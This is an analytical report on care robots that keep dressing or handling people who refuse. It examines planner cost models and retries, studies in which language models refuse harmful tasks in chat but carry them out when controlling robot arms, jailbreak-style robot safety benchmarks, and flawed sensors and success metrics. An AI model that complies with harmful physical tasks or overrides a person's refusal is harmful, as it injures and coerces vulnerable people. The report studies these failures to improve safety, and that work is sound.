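Planners that can decline an instruction still have this problem. *CATWAY* (2026) describes one that chooses between executing an instruction, asking a question and refusing, using costs set by the robot's operator. Executing costs 0 if the instruction is clear, feasible and permitted, and 20 if it is unsafe or not permitted. Asking costs 1 and 2 in those two cases, and refusing costs 4 and 0. Suppose the instruction is clear and feasible, and p is the probability that it is not permitted. The expected costs are then:

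- executing: 20p
- asking: 1 + p
- refusing: 4(1 − p)

Asking has a lower expected loss than executing once p passes 1/19, or about 5%, and refusing has the lowest expected loss above 60%. If the planner counted a pulled-back arm as evidence against permission, it would stop and ask very readily. But its categories describe the instruction, and the care worker's instruction is as clear and feasible after the woman pulls away as before. Whose permission counts is partly a legal matter, but the planner needs a way to record her objection whatever the law says.

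Finally, the planner may retry after a refusal. Retrying makes sense when a gripper drops a spoon, because the slip has no bearing on whether anyone wants the spoon. After a refusal, it is a planning fault, because the robot should have stopped instead of looking for another way to do the task. Suppose the woman gives in on 30% of attempts, independently each time. The chance that she ends up in the cardigan is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, after five attempts and 97% after ten. A log that recorded only the final outcome would make the robot look reliable at dressing her. A better planner might get the cardigan on her sooner, by approaching from behind or waiting until the television distracts her. A cap on retries would limit the harm, but the robot should not retry even once unless someone has asked her.

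A safety stop can end in the same way. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. A dressing robot is always near a person, so its developer would have to relax that rule or apply it to a smaller area, such as the gripper's path. If the person being dressed then moved her arm out of that path, the robot would start again.

### The 2023 chatbots and the mobility aid

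The best-known test of whether language models would approve harmful robot tasks is now mainly of historical interest. Azeem and colleagues ran it on four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat with Llama 2. They published the results in 2024 and a journal version in October 2025.

The prompt described a language model controlling a robot that had arms, could speak and received accurate descriptions of what its cameras saw. The chatbot then had to fill in a table, rating each task as acceptable or unacceptable and judging how feasible it was. The researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, and mixed in ordinary chores for comparison. They ran each list once with the acceptability column and once without.

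HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user. Many wheelchair users say that breaking their wheelchair is like breaking their legs. The researchers argue that a robot should move a mobility aid only with the user's permission, and the prompt did not mention permission.

This result matters for care robots because the same movement can help or harm. Moving a walking frame into the corner helps if its owner has just sat down and asked for the space, but strands her if she hasn't agreed. The chatbots were also worse at recognising harm in a plain description than under an alarming label. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A care instruction such as "Get her dressed by eight" also contains no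 alarming word, though following it could be harmful if she refuses.

The test was limited because the chatbots rated a list rather than controlling a robot, each condition was run only once, and all four models are now long out of date. When the journal version appeared, the researchers warned that language models should not be the only systems controlling robots in settings such as caregiving, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025). Results from 2023 chatbots are weak evidence for that warning today, but newer experiments support it better.

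### What the models of 2026 do

Current models refuse harmful requests far more often in conversation than when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the time when they saw camera images and moved a simulated robot's grippers. Six of the models then controlled a real robot's grippers in 612 trials and refused in 18% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

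In one version of the simulated test, the researchers told the models what each object was, and refusals stayed at 18%, so missing information does not explain the gap.

The timing of the refusals matters more for care. Of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first camera image. Sun, Leet and colleagues conclude that models seem to check for harm once at the start and rarely again. But a woman being helped into a cardigan may be sitting calmly with her arm out in the first image, and object only when the sleeve reaches her elbow.

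Grover found the same gap with household tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm and was given harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. It attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. In each of the other 11, it gave up because it had trouble handling the object. Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

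In the trial logs, 95% of the 464 calls to the model mentioned grasping and 0.6% mentioned the harm. Of the model's 44 cautious remarks, 42 were about the robot's own movement, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. A dressing robot whose planner followed the same pattern would pull the sleeve carefully without checking whether it should pull it at all.

Neither study included a care task, and both used small sets of instructions, so they cannot show how often a planner would override a refusal. Their tasks were also harmful from the start, whereas dressing someone is not, so a single check before the first movement would rightly approve it.

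### Safety benchmarks for robot models

Researchers have produced many safety benchmarks since 2025, but none of those discussed here appears to test how a robot responds to a person who resists care. Most test whether the model rejects a dangerous instruction or whether the robot moves without hurting anyone. But an instruction like "Get her dressed by eight" is not dangerous, and a robot that moves slowly and gently could carry it out against her will without injuring her.

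Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which tested models' grasp of physical safety and tried to improve it with written rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has three parts. These are 319 written scenarios based on American hospital injury reports, 287 short generated videos of accidents, and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift. An injury report could involve someone resisting help, but none of the three parts is designed to test for this.

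The video test would be easy to adapt for care. Models have to find the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested in September 2025, was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A care version could show someone being washed or dressed and ask when the robot should have stopped. Experienced carers could supply the answers, and people who receive care could help judge them.

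In July 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is the closest of these to what a care robot needs to do when a person resists, but the announcement describes uncertainty about the task and does not mention people who object to it. The newest set, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, returns to dangerous instructions, with 1,500 prompts meant to persuade a robot to cause harm.

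Other groups study what happens during the task. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests whether models reject malicious instructions and whether a robot can move around people's hands without hitting them. Avoiding hands is of limited use in dressing, where the robot has to touch the person. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) checks for unsafe states even when a robot arm has nominally completed its task, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that such unsafe successes remain common. Dressing a woman against her will would count as an unsafe success if a benchmark treated refusal as a safety matter. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the field's benchmarks into five categories, none of which concerns the wishes of the person the robot touches.

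### Drawing constraints from the situation

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that changes how a care robot performs a skill according to who and what is nearby. The software maps the room, the robot and the people together, and a language model uses the map to write constraints for each skill. For example, a robot feeding someone who is watching television should keep its arm out of their line of sight.

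Each constraint specifies a part of the robot, something in the scene, a quantity to measure (distance, region, orientation or velocity) and a limit. A filter then adjusts the robot's movements many times a second. The developers set hard constraints, such as a minimum distance from a person, which the filter always enforces. The filter may relax soft constraints, which include the user's preferences.

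That ranking could weaken a refusal. Suppose the woman has asked the robot to keep away from her sore shoulder, and the skill commands the gripper towards it at 5 cm per second. The filter minimises the squared change from the commanded speed plus the squared violation of each soft constraint. In a simplified one-dimensional case, at the edge of the area she wants left alone, it therefore minimises

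(v − 5)² + v²

where v is the gripper's speed in cm per second. The answer is 2.5, so the gripper crosses the line at half speed and slows further as it goes in. A hard constraint would have stopped it at the edge.

The researchers tested the system in 130 simulated homes and eight situations: eating while watching television or with company, cooking near the care recipient or with a caregiver present, bathing in a bathtub chair or in bed, and having one's hair combed while watching television or talking to a caregiver. The situations did not include refusal. The robot met all its constraints 96% of the time when feeding someone in front of the television but only 66% of the time when bathing someone in bed.

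The user study covered feeding and meal preparation, with two robot arms and five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. In the social dining scenarios, participants rated the full system significantly higher for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction than a version without the constraints. The researchers made no such comparison for the cooking scenario because they did not want to run the unconstrained version with a knife near people. The ratings suggest that the robot's behaviour improved, but offer little evidence about frail people or people with dementia.

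On the real robots, a force above a set limit triggered an emergency stop. But the system writes its constraints only once per skill, so a refusal when the sleeve is halfway on comes too late to change them. Wu and colleagues suggest adding rules about time, with operators such as "until". A useful first rule would be that the sleeve must not move until the person agrees, provided that something can detect agreement.

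### Better models and missing signals

Better models will probably help. A planner with a camera and a microphone could notice a woman saying no, crying or turning away even when the gripper registers nothing. Models are also improving quickly at related tasks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that a system using the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored 98.8% on resisting the ASIMOV-Jailbreak prompts, against 73.5% for ER 2. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives different figures, 99.5% and 82%, and adds that the share of tasks completed safely near people rose by 43%.

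But if the software passes on no sound or force data, even a more intelligent model has to infer whether the person is refusing from a picture of a stationary sleeve. Speed is also a problem. Wu and colleagues' system took about two seconds to write the constraints for one skill, and in that time the force from the 300 N/m spring pulling on a still arm would reach 30 N. The controller therefore has to yield first and then send the planner the reason.

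For now, the missing signal is the more urgent problem and probably the easier one to fix. When the woman pulls back, the controller could stop pulling and send the planner a message with the time, the body part, the force and any words she spoke. The planner would need an outcome called "declined", separate from "failed", and the software could withhold the retry option until she agrees to continue.

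The message alone may not be enough, because the models that stabbed the doll had it in view and some had identified it correctly. Grover's results suggest that the software should also ask the model directly whether the robot should go on. This takes one extra call and no second model, but Grover tried it only before the first movement, so its value partway through a task is unknown.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Actors would agree to be dressed and then refuse midway, and the same planner would receive messages about their resistance in only half the trials. If it stopped only in those trials, the missing signal would explain why it carries on after a refusal. If it carried on in both halves, sending it the signal would not be enough, and developers would have to change the model or the software's prompts.

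## Why the harm goes unnoticed

The planner receives information about a pull only if the robot has measured it. Dressing robots commonly measure force only at the wrist, just behind the gripper. The gripper and a length of cloth lie between that sensor and the woman's skin.

### What a wrist sensor misses

*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) describes the force-avoiding system that Hao and colleagues later compared with their own. Its safety goal is to keep the garment's force on the body below a threshold at every moment. The system approximates that force by the reading at the robot's end-effector (its gripper or tool). This works reasonably well when a loose sleeve drags an arm in one direction, but badly when several forces act on the arm at once, because a wrist sensor measures only their sum. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019) models the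 sensor this way, as a single total with three values for force and three for torque (twisting).

Suppose the gripper has closed on the woman's forearm through the sleeve, with its two fingers pressing from opposite sides at 40 N each. The forces point in opposite directions, so the wrist sensor reads 40 − 40 = 0 N. They also act along the same line, so the torque is zero. A sensor in each finger would detect the squeeze, but it would miss a tight strap or cuff further along the arm, which also presses inwards from all sides and adds nothing to the total force at the wrist sensor.

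The reading can also be too low without being zero. Suppose the cuff has caught on her thumb, her elbow is bent at a right angle, and the gripper pulls the taut fabric towards her shoulder with 15 N. If we ignore friction, the fabric pulls on her elbow with 15 N towards the shoulder and 15 N towards the hand. Together these forces press on the elbow with √(15² + 15²), or about 21 N, and the cuff pulls on her thumb with another 15 N, but the sensor reads only 15 N. The pressure on her skin also depends on the contact area. A force of 20 N spread over 40 cm² of forearm is a pressure of 0.5 N/cm², but under a 2 cm² fold of cloth it is 10 N/cm².

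In *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2017) tried to calculate the missing detail. They simulated 10,800 attempts to pull a hospital gown onto an arm and recorded the force at 37 points on the fist, forearm and upper arm. A simulator can supply these forces exactly, but they are very hard to measure on a real person. They then trained a neural network to estimate all 37 forces from the gripper's position, movement and force readings. The controller penalised the sum of the estimated forces' magnitudes, so two opposing 40 N forces would count as 80 N instead of cancelling out.

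The method worked well on a real robot, which pulled a gown onto the arms of 10 people with lower forces and few snags. But the network still depends on readings from the gripper. If a tight strap and a loose one produce the same readings, it will give the same estimate for both.

Cameras don't solve the problem, because the garment covers the arm. Hao and colleagues note that a small change in the angle of the elbow can make a sleeve snag, and that the camera often cannot detect it. Capacitive sensors, which detect a nearby body electrically, are a partial remedy. *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019) explains that they can locate a limb through clothing and follow its movement before the robot applies any force. This helps the robot avoid pressing on the arm, but the sensors measure the arm's position, not the pressure on it.

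Developers of rehabilitation robots have struggled with the same problem for years. Some of these robots strap onto a patient's legs with cuffs and move them through a walking pattern. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues explain in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (2020) that nobody had a reliable way to measure shear, the sideways drag on skin, under the cuffs. Load cells are accurate but bulky and expensive. Thin force-sensitive resistors fit more easily, but humidity and curved surfaces, both present under a cuff on a sweating leg, distort their readings.

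Software can then remove some of what the sensors do pick up. The robot in Hao and colleagues' study calculated force from its joint torques, which gives noisy readings, so they smoothed the readings with a moving average that favours recent values. Suppose, for illustration, that each new average is 20% of the latest reading plus 80% of the previous average. If the average is 5 N and the robot then jerks the sleeve with 40 N for two readings, the smoothed force rises to 12 N and then to 17.6 N, which is too low to trigger a rule that stops the robot at 18 N of smoothed force.

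Adding up forces over time also hides peaks. Hao and colleagues' version of the older force-avoiding policy used a threshold of 40 N in total over the next five steps, so one step of 32 N followed by four of 2 N would pass. A robot needs some smoothing to avoid reacting to noise, but a peak that lasts a fifth of a second can still hurt.

### How a forced dressing counts as a success

Researchers usually judge a dressing robot by the dressed-arm ratio, the length of arm inside the sleeve divided by the length of the whole arm. If a woman's arm is 54 cm long and the sleeve covers 46 cm, the ratio is 0.85, whether she held her arm out or cried the whole time.

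The ratio also doesn't show why a trial ended. Hao and colleagues ended a trial if the robot stopped making progress or the participant asked to stop, among other reasons. A sleeve halfway up the arm scores about 0.5 whether the cuff snagged or the participant wanted to stop. When scores are averaged over many trials, both cases count as poor dressing.

After each trial, participants also rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including whether the force was appropriate and whether the process was comfortable. These ratings capture some of what coverage misses, but only from people who can use such a scale. A person whose resistance the robot had overcome could truthfully agree with the fourth statement, that the robot was robust to the participant's arm motion.

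Suppose two robots each make 100 attempts to dress someone, and the person refuses in 20 of them. Each robot fails 10 times for mechanical reasons when the person is willing. Robot A dresses the person in the other 90 attempts, including the 20 refusals. Robot B stops whenever the person refuses.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed a willing person | 70 | 70 |
| Dressed a person who refused | 20 | 0 |
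| Stopped after a refusal | 0 | 20 |
| Failed for mechanical reasons | 10 | 10 |
| Completion rate | 90% | 70% |
| Did what the person wanted, where it could be done | 70% | 90% |

A buyer who compared completion rates would choose robot A.

A policy can also be trained on the same measure. In Hao and colleagues' image comparisons, the stated goal was "successfully dressing the jacket onto the arm", so a picture of a sleeve on a pinned arm could be chosen over another picture. The researchers had also cropped the camera's three-dimensional data to the area around the participant's right arm, so the reward model trained on these choices had little or no facial expression to learn from.

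They then compared the labels by how much of the upper arm the trained policies covered. In a test with three participants, policies trained with only the model's labels covered 66%, policies trained with only the later-is-better labels covered 61%, and policies trained with a mixture covered 73%. A labelling method that marked distress as a bad outcome could easily have come last in such a test.

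### Pain that people don't report

Asking people with dementia whether something hurts often misses pain. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) covers 156 residents of seven Maryland nursing homes, all with a record of pain or receiving treatment for it. When staff questioned 133 of them, 13% reported pain. Researchers also watched the residents during activities such as bathing or changing position, scored their breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily someone could console them, and found signs of pain in 27%.

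The two figures come from different moments, so some of the gap may reflect real changes in pain. But the staff's questions are also flawed, because they ask people with poor memories to recall the past five days. Under the American assessment rules, staff should have observed the 66 residents with the most severe cognitive impairment instead of relying on questions, but they did so for only 14.

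Estimates of how many residents with dementia are in pain vary widely. *A systematic review of prevalence of pain in nursing home residents* found self-reported rates from 8.6% in a Swedish study to 79.6% in an Italian one, which counted only residents who could answer reliably. *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia* gives a documented range of 35% to 43% and a possible range of 60% to 80%. According to *Systematic review of prevalence of pain among people with dementia*, relatives caring for a person with mild to moderate dementia failed to report pain in one in four instances where the person said they had it.

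Harm goes unnoticed partly because of the observer. *PAIN MANAGEMENT FOR OLDER ADULTS LIVING WITH DEMENTIA IN NURSING HOME COMMUNITIES* (Resnick, 2024) lists among the reasons that people accept pain as normal and that staff who see it every day become desensitised to it. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (Morris, McCloskey and Bulman, 2022) describes a common belief that people who do not voice pain do not feel it. Resnick and colleagues cite a review of 18 experimental studies that contradicts this belief. When researchers applied heat, pressure or mild shocks, people with dementia consistently felt pain and found it more unpleasant than other people did.

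A developer who used staff reports to label recordings as painful or painless would therefore teach the robot these errors. Observation during care would give better labels. *The Prevalence of Pain in Chronic Diseases* suggests that assessing people while they move probably detects more pain than assessing them at rest, and a care robot has to move them anyway. In *More than just a task*, a care worker explains that when residents with cognitive impairment are in pain, they cannot say so and will not help with their care, but "will tense". A robot might register that tension as stiffness in the arm, but a system that scored only coverage would treat the stiffness as an obstacle.

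### When a person stops resisting

Some people stop resisting because they have given up. For *Routinized violence* (2025), Goodman, Funk and colleagues interviewed Canadian care-home workers and observed daily life in two homes. In one scene, two aides lifted a man to his feet without warning. He cried out, then walked along with them. The researchers wondered whether the aides knew him well enough to tell when he was truly distressed, or did not care. If a robot had lifted him, its force readings would have shown brief resistance, then cooperation.

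Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 residents of two Norwegian homes for *Residents’ experiences of paternalism in nursing homes* and found that they commonly gave up decisions to staff. One woman described saying no and being urged to continue, which left her "nothing to do, but to just do it". She was glad of the pressure, because she usually managed the task and wanted someone who would not give up on her. Another rarely called for staff because she or he wanted to stay on good terms with them. Compliance after a "no" can therefore mean different things, and the researchers learned which only by interviewing the residents.

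All 11 residents could discuss their experience. There is much less evidence about people who cannot, and the closest comparison comes from psychiatry. *Patients’ experiences and perceptions of physical restraint in psychiatric care*, a study at a hospital in Tanzania, identified "fear-based compliance" among patients whom staff had restrained. Some people with dementia seem likely to respond to force in the same way, but the study does not establish that.

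Suppose the robot dresses the woman every morning, and the peak force she exerts against it falls from 25 N in the first week to 4 N in the fourth. She may have come to trust the robot, grown weaker, or learned that pulling achieves nothing. In each case the sleeve goes on more easily and the force penalty shrinks. A policy that kept learning from these sessions would therefore receive its highest rewards once she stopped resisting, even if she stopped because she had given up.

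Force can also make people resist more. NIHR's *steps to better understanding resistant behaviours*, a summary of research on British hospital wards, reports that staff often met resistance with raised voices, repeated instructions and containment, which set off further resistance. A manager in Goodman and colleagues' study believed that staff had caused one resident's violent reactions by holding him down. So a rise or fall in resistance doesn't by itself show how well the care is going.

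### Bruises and care records

If the robot bruises the woman's forearm, somebody has to connect the bruise with the robot. Frail skin bruises and tears easily. By the time a carer notices the mark, the woman may have knocked her arm on a bed rail or wheelchair, and several people may have helped her move. Morris and colleagues give an invented but realistic example in which a care worker catches a resident's arm to stop her from hitting someone and later finds a small skin tear. The tear becomes infected, and the resident eventually dies after a chain of complications. A death certificate might well record the infection but not the grip that led to it.

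Staff also have reasons to prepare an explanation in advance. A nurse in Goodman and colleagues' study warned coworkers against pressing on a resident's arms, because "if their family comes in and there's bruises, you're done". If the resident started flailing, they should all chart it. The nurse also told them to give up on changing a man's clothes if he fought too hard, so the advice was partly meant to prevent injury. But several matching entries about flailing also provide an explanation for any bruise that appears later. The interviewees had all experienced violence at work, and the study does not estimate how common the practice is.

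A robot could make such an explanation more convincing. An automatic entry such as "unexpected user movement, 22 N" looks like a neutral measurement, but it gives the woman's movement as the cause. She may have moved because the robot was hurting her.

Care records already describe refusal as a fault in the person. *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly* examined records from residents' last week of life, 72% of which noted "behaviours of concern". These included pushing staff's hands away, screaming when woken, and wincing when repositioned. Wincing is one of the signs observers use to detect pain. Morris and colleagues argue that forceful care becomes so habitual that staff no longer see it as harm, although they base this on only five articles about residential dementia care.

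Restraint statistics are unlikely to reveal the harm either. *Definition and Measurement of Physical and Chemical Restraint in Long-Term Care* reviewed how researchers measure restraint and found just one study that covered washing people against their resistance or feeding them against their will. Under most of these measures, a care home could hold someone down for a wash every morning and still report no restraint.

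### What incident databases contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs MAUDE, a large public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and care facilities must report to it, while reporting is voluntary for health professionals and patients. In practice, manufacturers submit most of the reports, and *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use* puts the share from facilities such as hospitals at about 5%. The database also lacks reliable figures on how many devices are in use, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it.

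Patient lifts are the nearest widely used equivalent of a lifting robot. The FDA's *TPLC* page for lifts that do not run on mains power lists 438 reports in 2025 and 1,459 so far in 2026. The page does not explain the increase, which could as easily reflect a change in reporting as a change in safety. Since 2021 the reports have included 480 falls, 180 bone fractures, 130 bruises and 18 skin tears. The list of patient problems has no entry for refusal, and the nearest phrase, "Physical Resistance/Sticking", is listed as a device fault.

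A lift injury during a struggle could therefore enter the database as a fall or as a problem with how staff used the lift. FDA's *patient lifts* guidance likewise attributes the risk to improper use. Some reports give almost no detail. NELP's *A sample of patient injuries from Lifting Devices* reproduces one from 2018 in which a lift "severely injured" a person at home, with no known device problem and no further information. In Britain, NHS England (2019) warned of 78 reports about hoists, including three deaths and nine severe injuries. In its example, a patient hoisted by one staff member, against procedure, fell from the sling, broke both ankles and later died. The account does not mention whether the patient had objected or struggled.

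Powered exoskeletons, which strap to the legs and move them, have produced far fewer reports. The FDA's *TPLC* page for these devices lists 17 from 2021 to 2025, and fractures are the most common injury. Seven of the reports identify no problem with the device or its use. Only public incident reports revealed how serious fractures were. *Risk and adverse events related to lower limb exoskeletons* (2018) found that earlier research had not considered them.

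Even in a closely monitored trial, the cause of an injury can be hard to establish. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, two people had heel fractures linked to the exoskeleton, although neither had fallen. X-rays suggested that the fractures might have been there before the trial, but the researchers could not be sure because they had not X-rayed participants' feet beforehand. After they added foot X-rays to their screening, they found no more fractures linked to the device.

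Research papers leave out many injuries as well. Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects. Bessler and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, with 985 participants, and included only studies that made some statement about harm. Eighteen reported adverse events, but so incompletely that the reviewers could say only that at least 169 events had affected between 79 and 124 people. Damage to skin and soft tissue was the most common. The newest of these reviews, *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (August 2026), still found that monitoring varied considerably across 38 studies. Most of the events were mild, such as redness, pressure marks and muscle fatigue.

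None of these databases or reviews documents an injury caused by a robot overriding a person's refusal. This is some evidence that such injuries are not yet a large, recognised problem, as expected when so few robots perform whole care tasks, but it is poor evidence that the robots are safe. An injury of this kind can be identified only if somebody notices it, connects it with the robot, reports it and mentions the refusal. If each of these steps happened half the time, independently of the others, only one injury in 16 would be identifiable. People can also be harmed without being injured, for example when a robot dresses a woman against her will without leaving a mark, and then there is no injury to report.

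### Records that would reveal the harm

In *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Dementia Patients by Care Robots*, Cooney, Ong and colleagues (2019) propose using reports and audits to hold care robots to account. An audit can detect that a robot dressed someone by force only if the records differ from those of a dressing the person accepted, so coverage and completion rates are not enough.

The robot should keep its unsmoothed force readings for each region of the body. Touch sensors on the gripper and arms could supply some of them, and estimates like those of Erickson and colleagues could supply others, provided the robot labels them as estimates in its log. Storage is not an obstacle, because readings from 37 points, 100 times a second, amount to about 2.2 million numbers in a ten-minute dressing, or less than 5 megabytes at two bytes each.

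The log should also include every attempt, with the person's response and the reason the attempt ended. An invented morning might look like this:

| Time | Peak force on left forearm | Her response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:31 | 24 N | Pulled back, said no | Robot stopped |
| 7:36 | 22 N | Pulled back | Robot stopped |
| 7:41 | 6 N | None | Sleeve fully on |

A log of only the final result would show a gentle and complete dressing. The full log shows that the robot tried twice more after she had said no, and that she stopped resisting on the third attempt. That would give a reviewer reason to ask a carer who knows her what had changed. An observed pain score from each session would also help, since force readings can be the same whether she is content or has given up.

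Finally, a carer should check her skin before and after the routine and mark any redness, bruise or tear on a diagram of the body. The first check serves the same purpose as the foot X-rays in the exoskeleton trial. A bruise may take a day or more to show, so one check straight afterwards is not enough. Checks on days when a person dresses her would provide a comparison. If a new mark appears on her left forearm where the force peaked at 24 N, the robot is a likely cause.

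These records reduce her privacy because they describe intimate care in detail, so the care home should limit who can read them. Force readings are less intrusive than video of her being dressed. The skin checks are also intrusive because they involve looking at and touching her body, and she may refuse them as well. A carer can do them while washing her to spare her an extra procedure. If she refuses, the carer should record the refusal, because someone could later mistake a blank entry for clear skin.

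## Force limits for frail bodies

A useful force limit has to account for the area, direction and duration of the force, and for the body that receives it. A peak of 24 N would probably leave no trace if it were spread over a young man's thigh, but it could tear the skin on the back of an old woman's hand if it were applied under the edge of a buckle. The peak force in the robot's log is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot caused a bruise.

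### How force injures

A small contact area concentrates even a weak force. A feeding robot that pushes with 2 N exerts a pressure of 0.5 N/cm² through the 4 cm² back of a spoon, but 100 N/cm² through a fork tip of 0.02 cm².

Shear can tear the skin. If a cuff presses on the forearm with 10 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.5 (an illustrative value), the cuff can drag the skin sideways with up to 5 N before it slips. Skin thins with age and its outer layer becomes less firmly anchored, so this drag can peel back a flap of skin. Washing and dressing involve shear because the cloth has to move along the body.

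How strongly a pull twists a limb depends on its leverage as well as its force. Suppose the woman's elbow is bent at a right angle and the robot pulls her wrist sideways with 18 N, 25 cm from the elbow. This applies a torque of 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 newton-metres to her upper arm. The same pull along her forearm would not twist her upper arm. A healthy shoulder turns with the pull, but a stiff one soon reaches the end of its range, and then the bone and ligaments take the load.

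The mouth combines several of these hazards. The gums and palate are soft, a spoon between the teeth acts as a lever, and a person who bites down or turns away cannot easily escape the spoon. If the robot then pulls the spoon out at its normal speed, it also pulls on the person's teeth.

Engineers also distinguish contacts by whether the body part can move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, such as a bed rail, and the force lasts. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, so the force is brief. Certifico reproduces the formal definitions, which concern a worker and a robot in a factory cell. Neither definition fits a sleeve well, because nothing clamps the woman's arm against a hard surface, but her arm can't recoil from the fabric around it. The quasi-static limits are the safer comparison because they are lower.

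### Where the published limits come from

The best-known force limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which are industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. The Robot Report and SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, now includes the specification.

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by Germany's statutory accident insurance body (DGUV), lists a peak pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body and a total force limit for each wider region. A robot has to meet both. The table gives some of the limits for clamping, alongside lower or higher values that researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German engineering institute, later proposed from their own experiments.

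| Region (point measured) | ISO/TS 15066 force | ISO/TS 15066 pressure | Fraunhofer force | Fraunhofer pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 40 N | 40 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 80 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Abdomen (muscle) | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 60 N | 50 N/cm² |
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 150 N | 190 N/cm² | 100 N | 70 N/cm² |
| Forearm (muscle) | 160 N | 180 N/cm² | 100 N | 50 N/cm² |
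| Hand (back, weaker hand) | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 150 N | 170 N/cm² |
| Thigh (muscle) | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | 140 N | 70 N/cm² |
| Lower leg (shin) | 130 N | 220 N/cm² | 150 N | 130 N/cm² |

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the University of Mainz study from which the ISO pressure limits come. A machine pressed a square plunger, 14 mm wide with rounded edges, against each of the 29 points on about 100 people. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second until the participant pressed a button to report that the pressure had become painful. The study produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

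Each limit is the third quartile of the participants' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of them had already felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. That pressure therefore hurts most people slightly.

The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. For transient contact, the specification doubles the clamping values, also based on published literature, but it gives no transient values for the skull, forehead or face.

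Fraunhofer's experiments were meant to replace these provisional figures. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes how the team clamped participants with the same kind of machine as in Mainz and struck them with a pendulum. For blunt contact, they used a foam pad 30 mm across. They increased the load until the participant felt slight pain. None of the tests led to an insurance claim. Doctors ruled out testing the neck muscles because pressure on nearby nerves could make someone faint.

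The new pressure limits are far lower at most points. On the forearm muscle, the limit falls from 180 to 50 N/cm², although both teams used a plunger of the same shape. Nobody has fully explained the gap, but a Korean team that repeated the clamping tests on 90 men got values much closer to Fraunhofer's. Some of the Mainz figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the abdomen, the study's upper pressure value was 335 N/cm² and its force threshold was 36 N. Dividing the force by the pressure gives a contact area of about 0.1 cm², although the plunger's area was nearly 2 cm² and it was pressing on soft tissue.

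Doubling the clamping limit to set the impact limit also seems to allow too much force on some parts of the body. For the deltoid, ISO/TS 15066 allows 300 N (2 × 150 N), but the Fraunhofer limit for a blunt impact is 110 N.

### Why limits for workers do not suit care

ISO (2016) restricts ISO/TS 15066 to industrial robots but notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. The newer standard explicitly excludes healthcare and lifting or transporting people from its part on robot applications (ISO, 2025). A developer can borrow the limits for a care robot, but cannot cite the standards as evidence that they are safe for that use.

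The participants in the experiments were also very different from care-home residents. Fraunhofer's 112 participants were of working age, and doctors excluded anyone whose health problems might put them at risk or distort the results. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later pendulum study in South Korea, tested 37 men aged 19 to 32 and excluded people with chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In that study, a sharper edge caused pain at a lower force, so even for young men one force limit per body region may not be enough.

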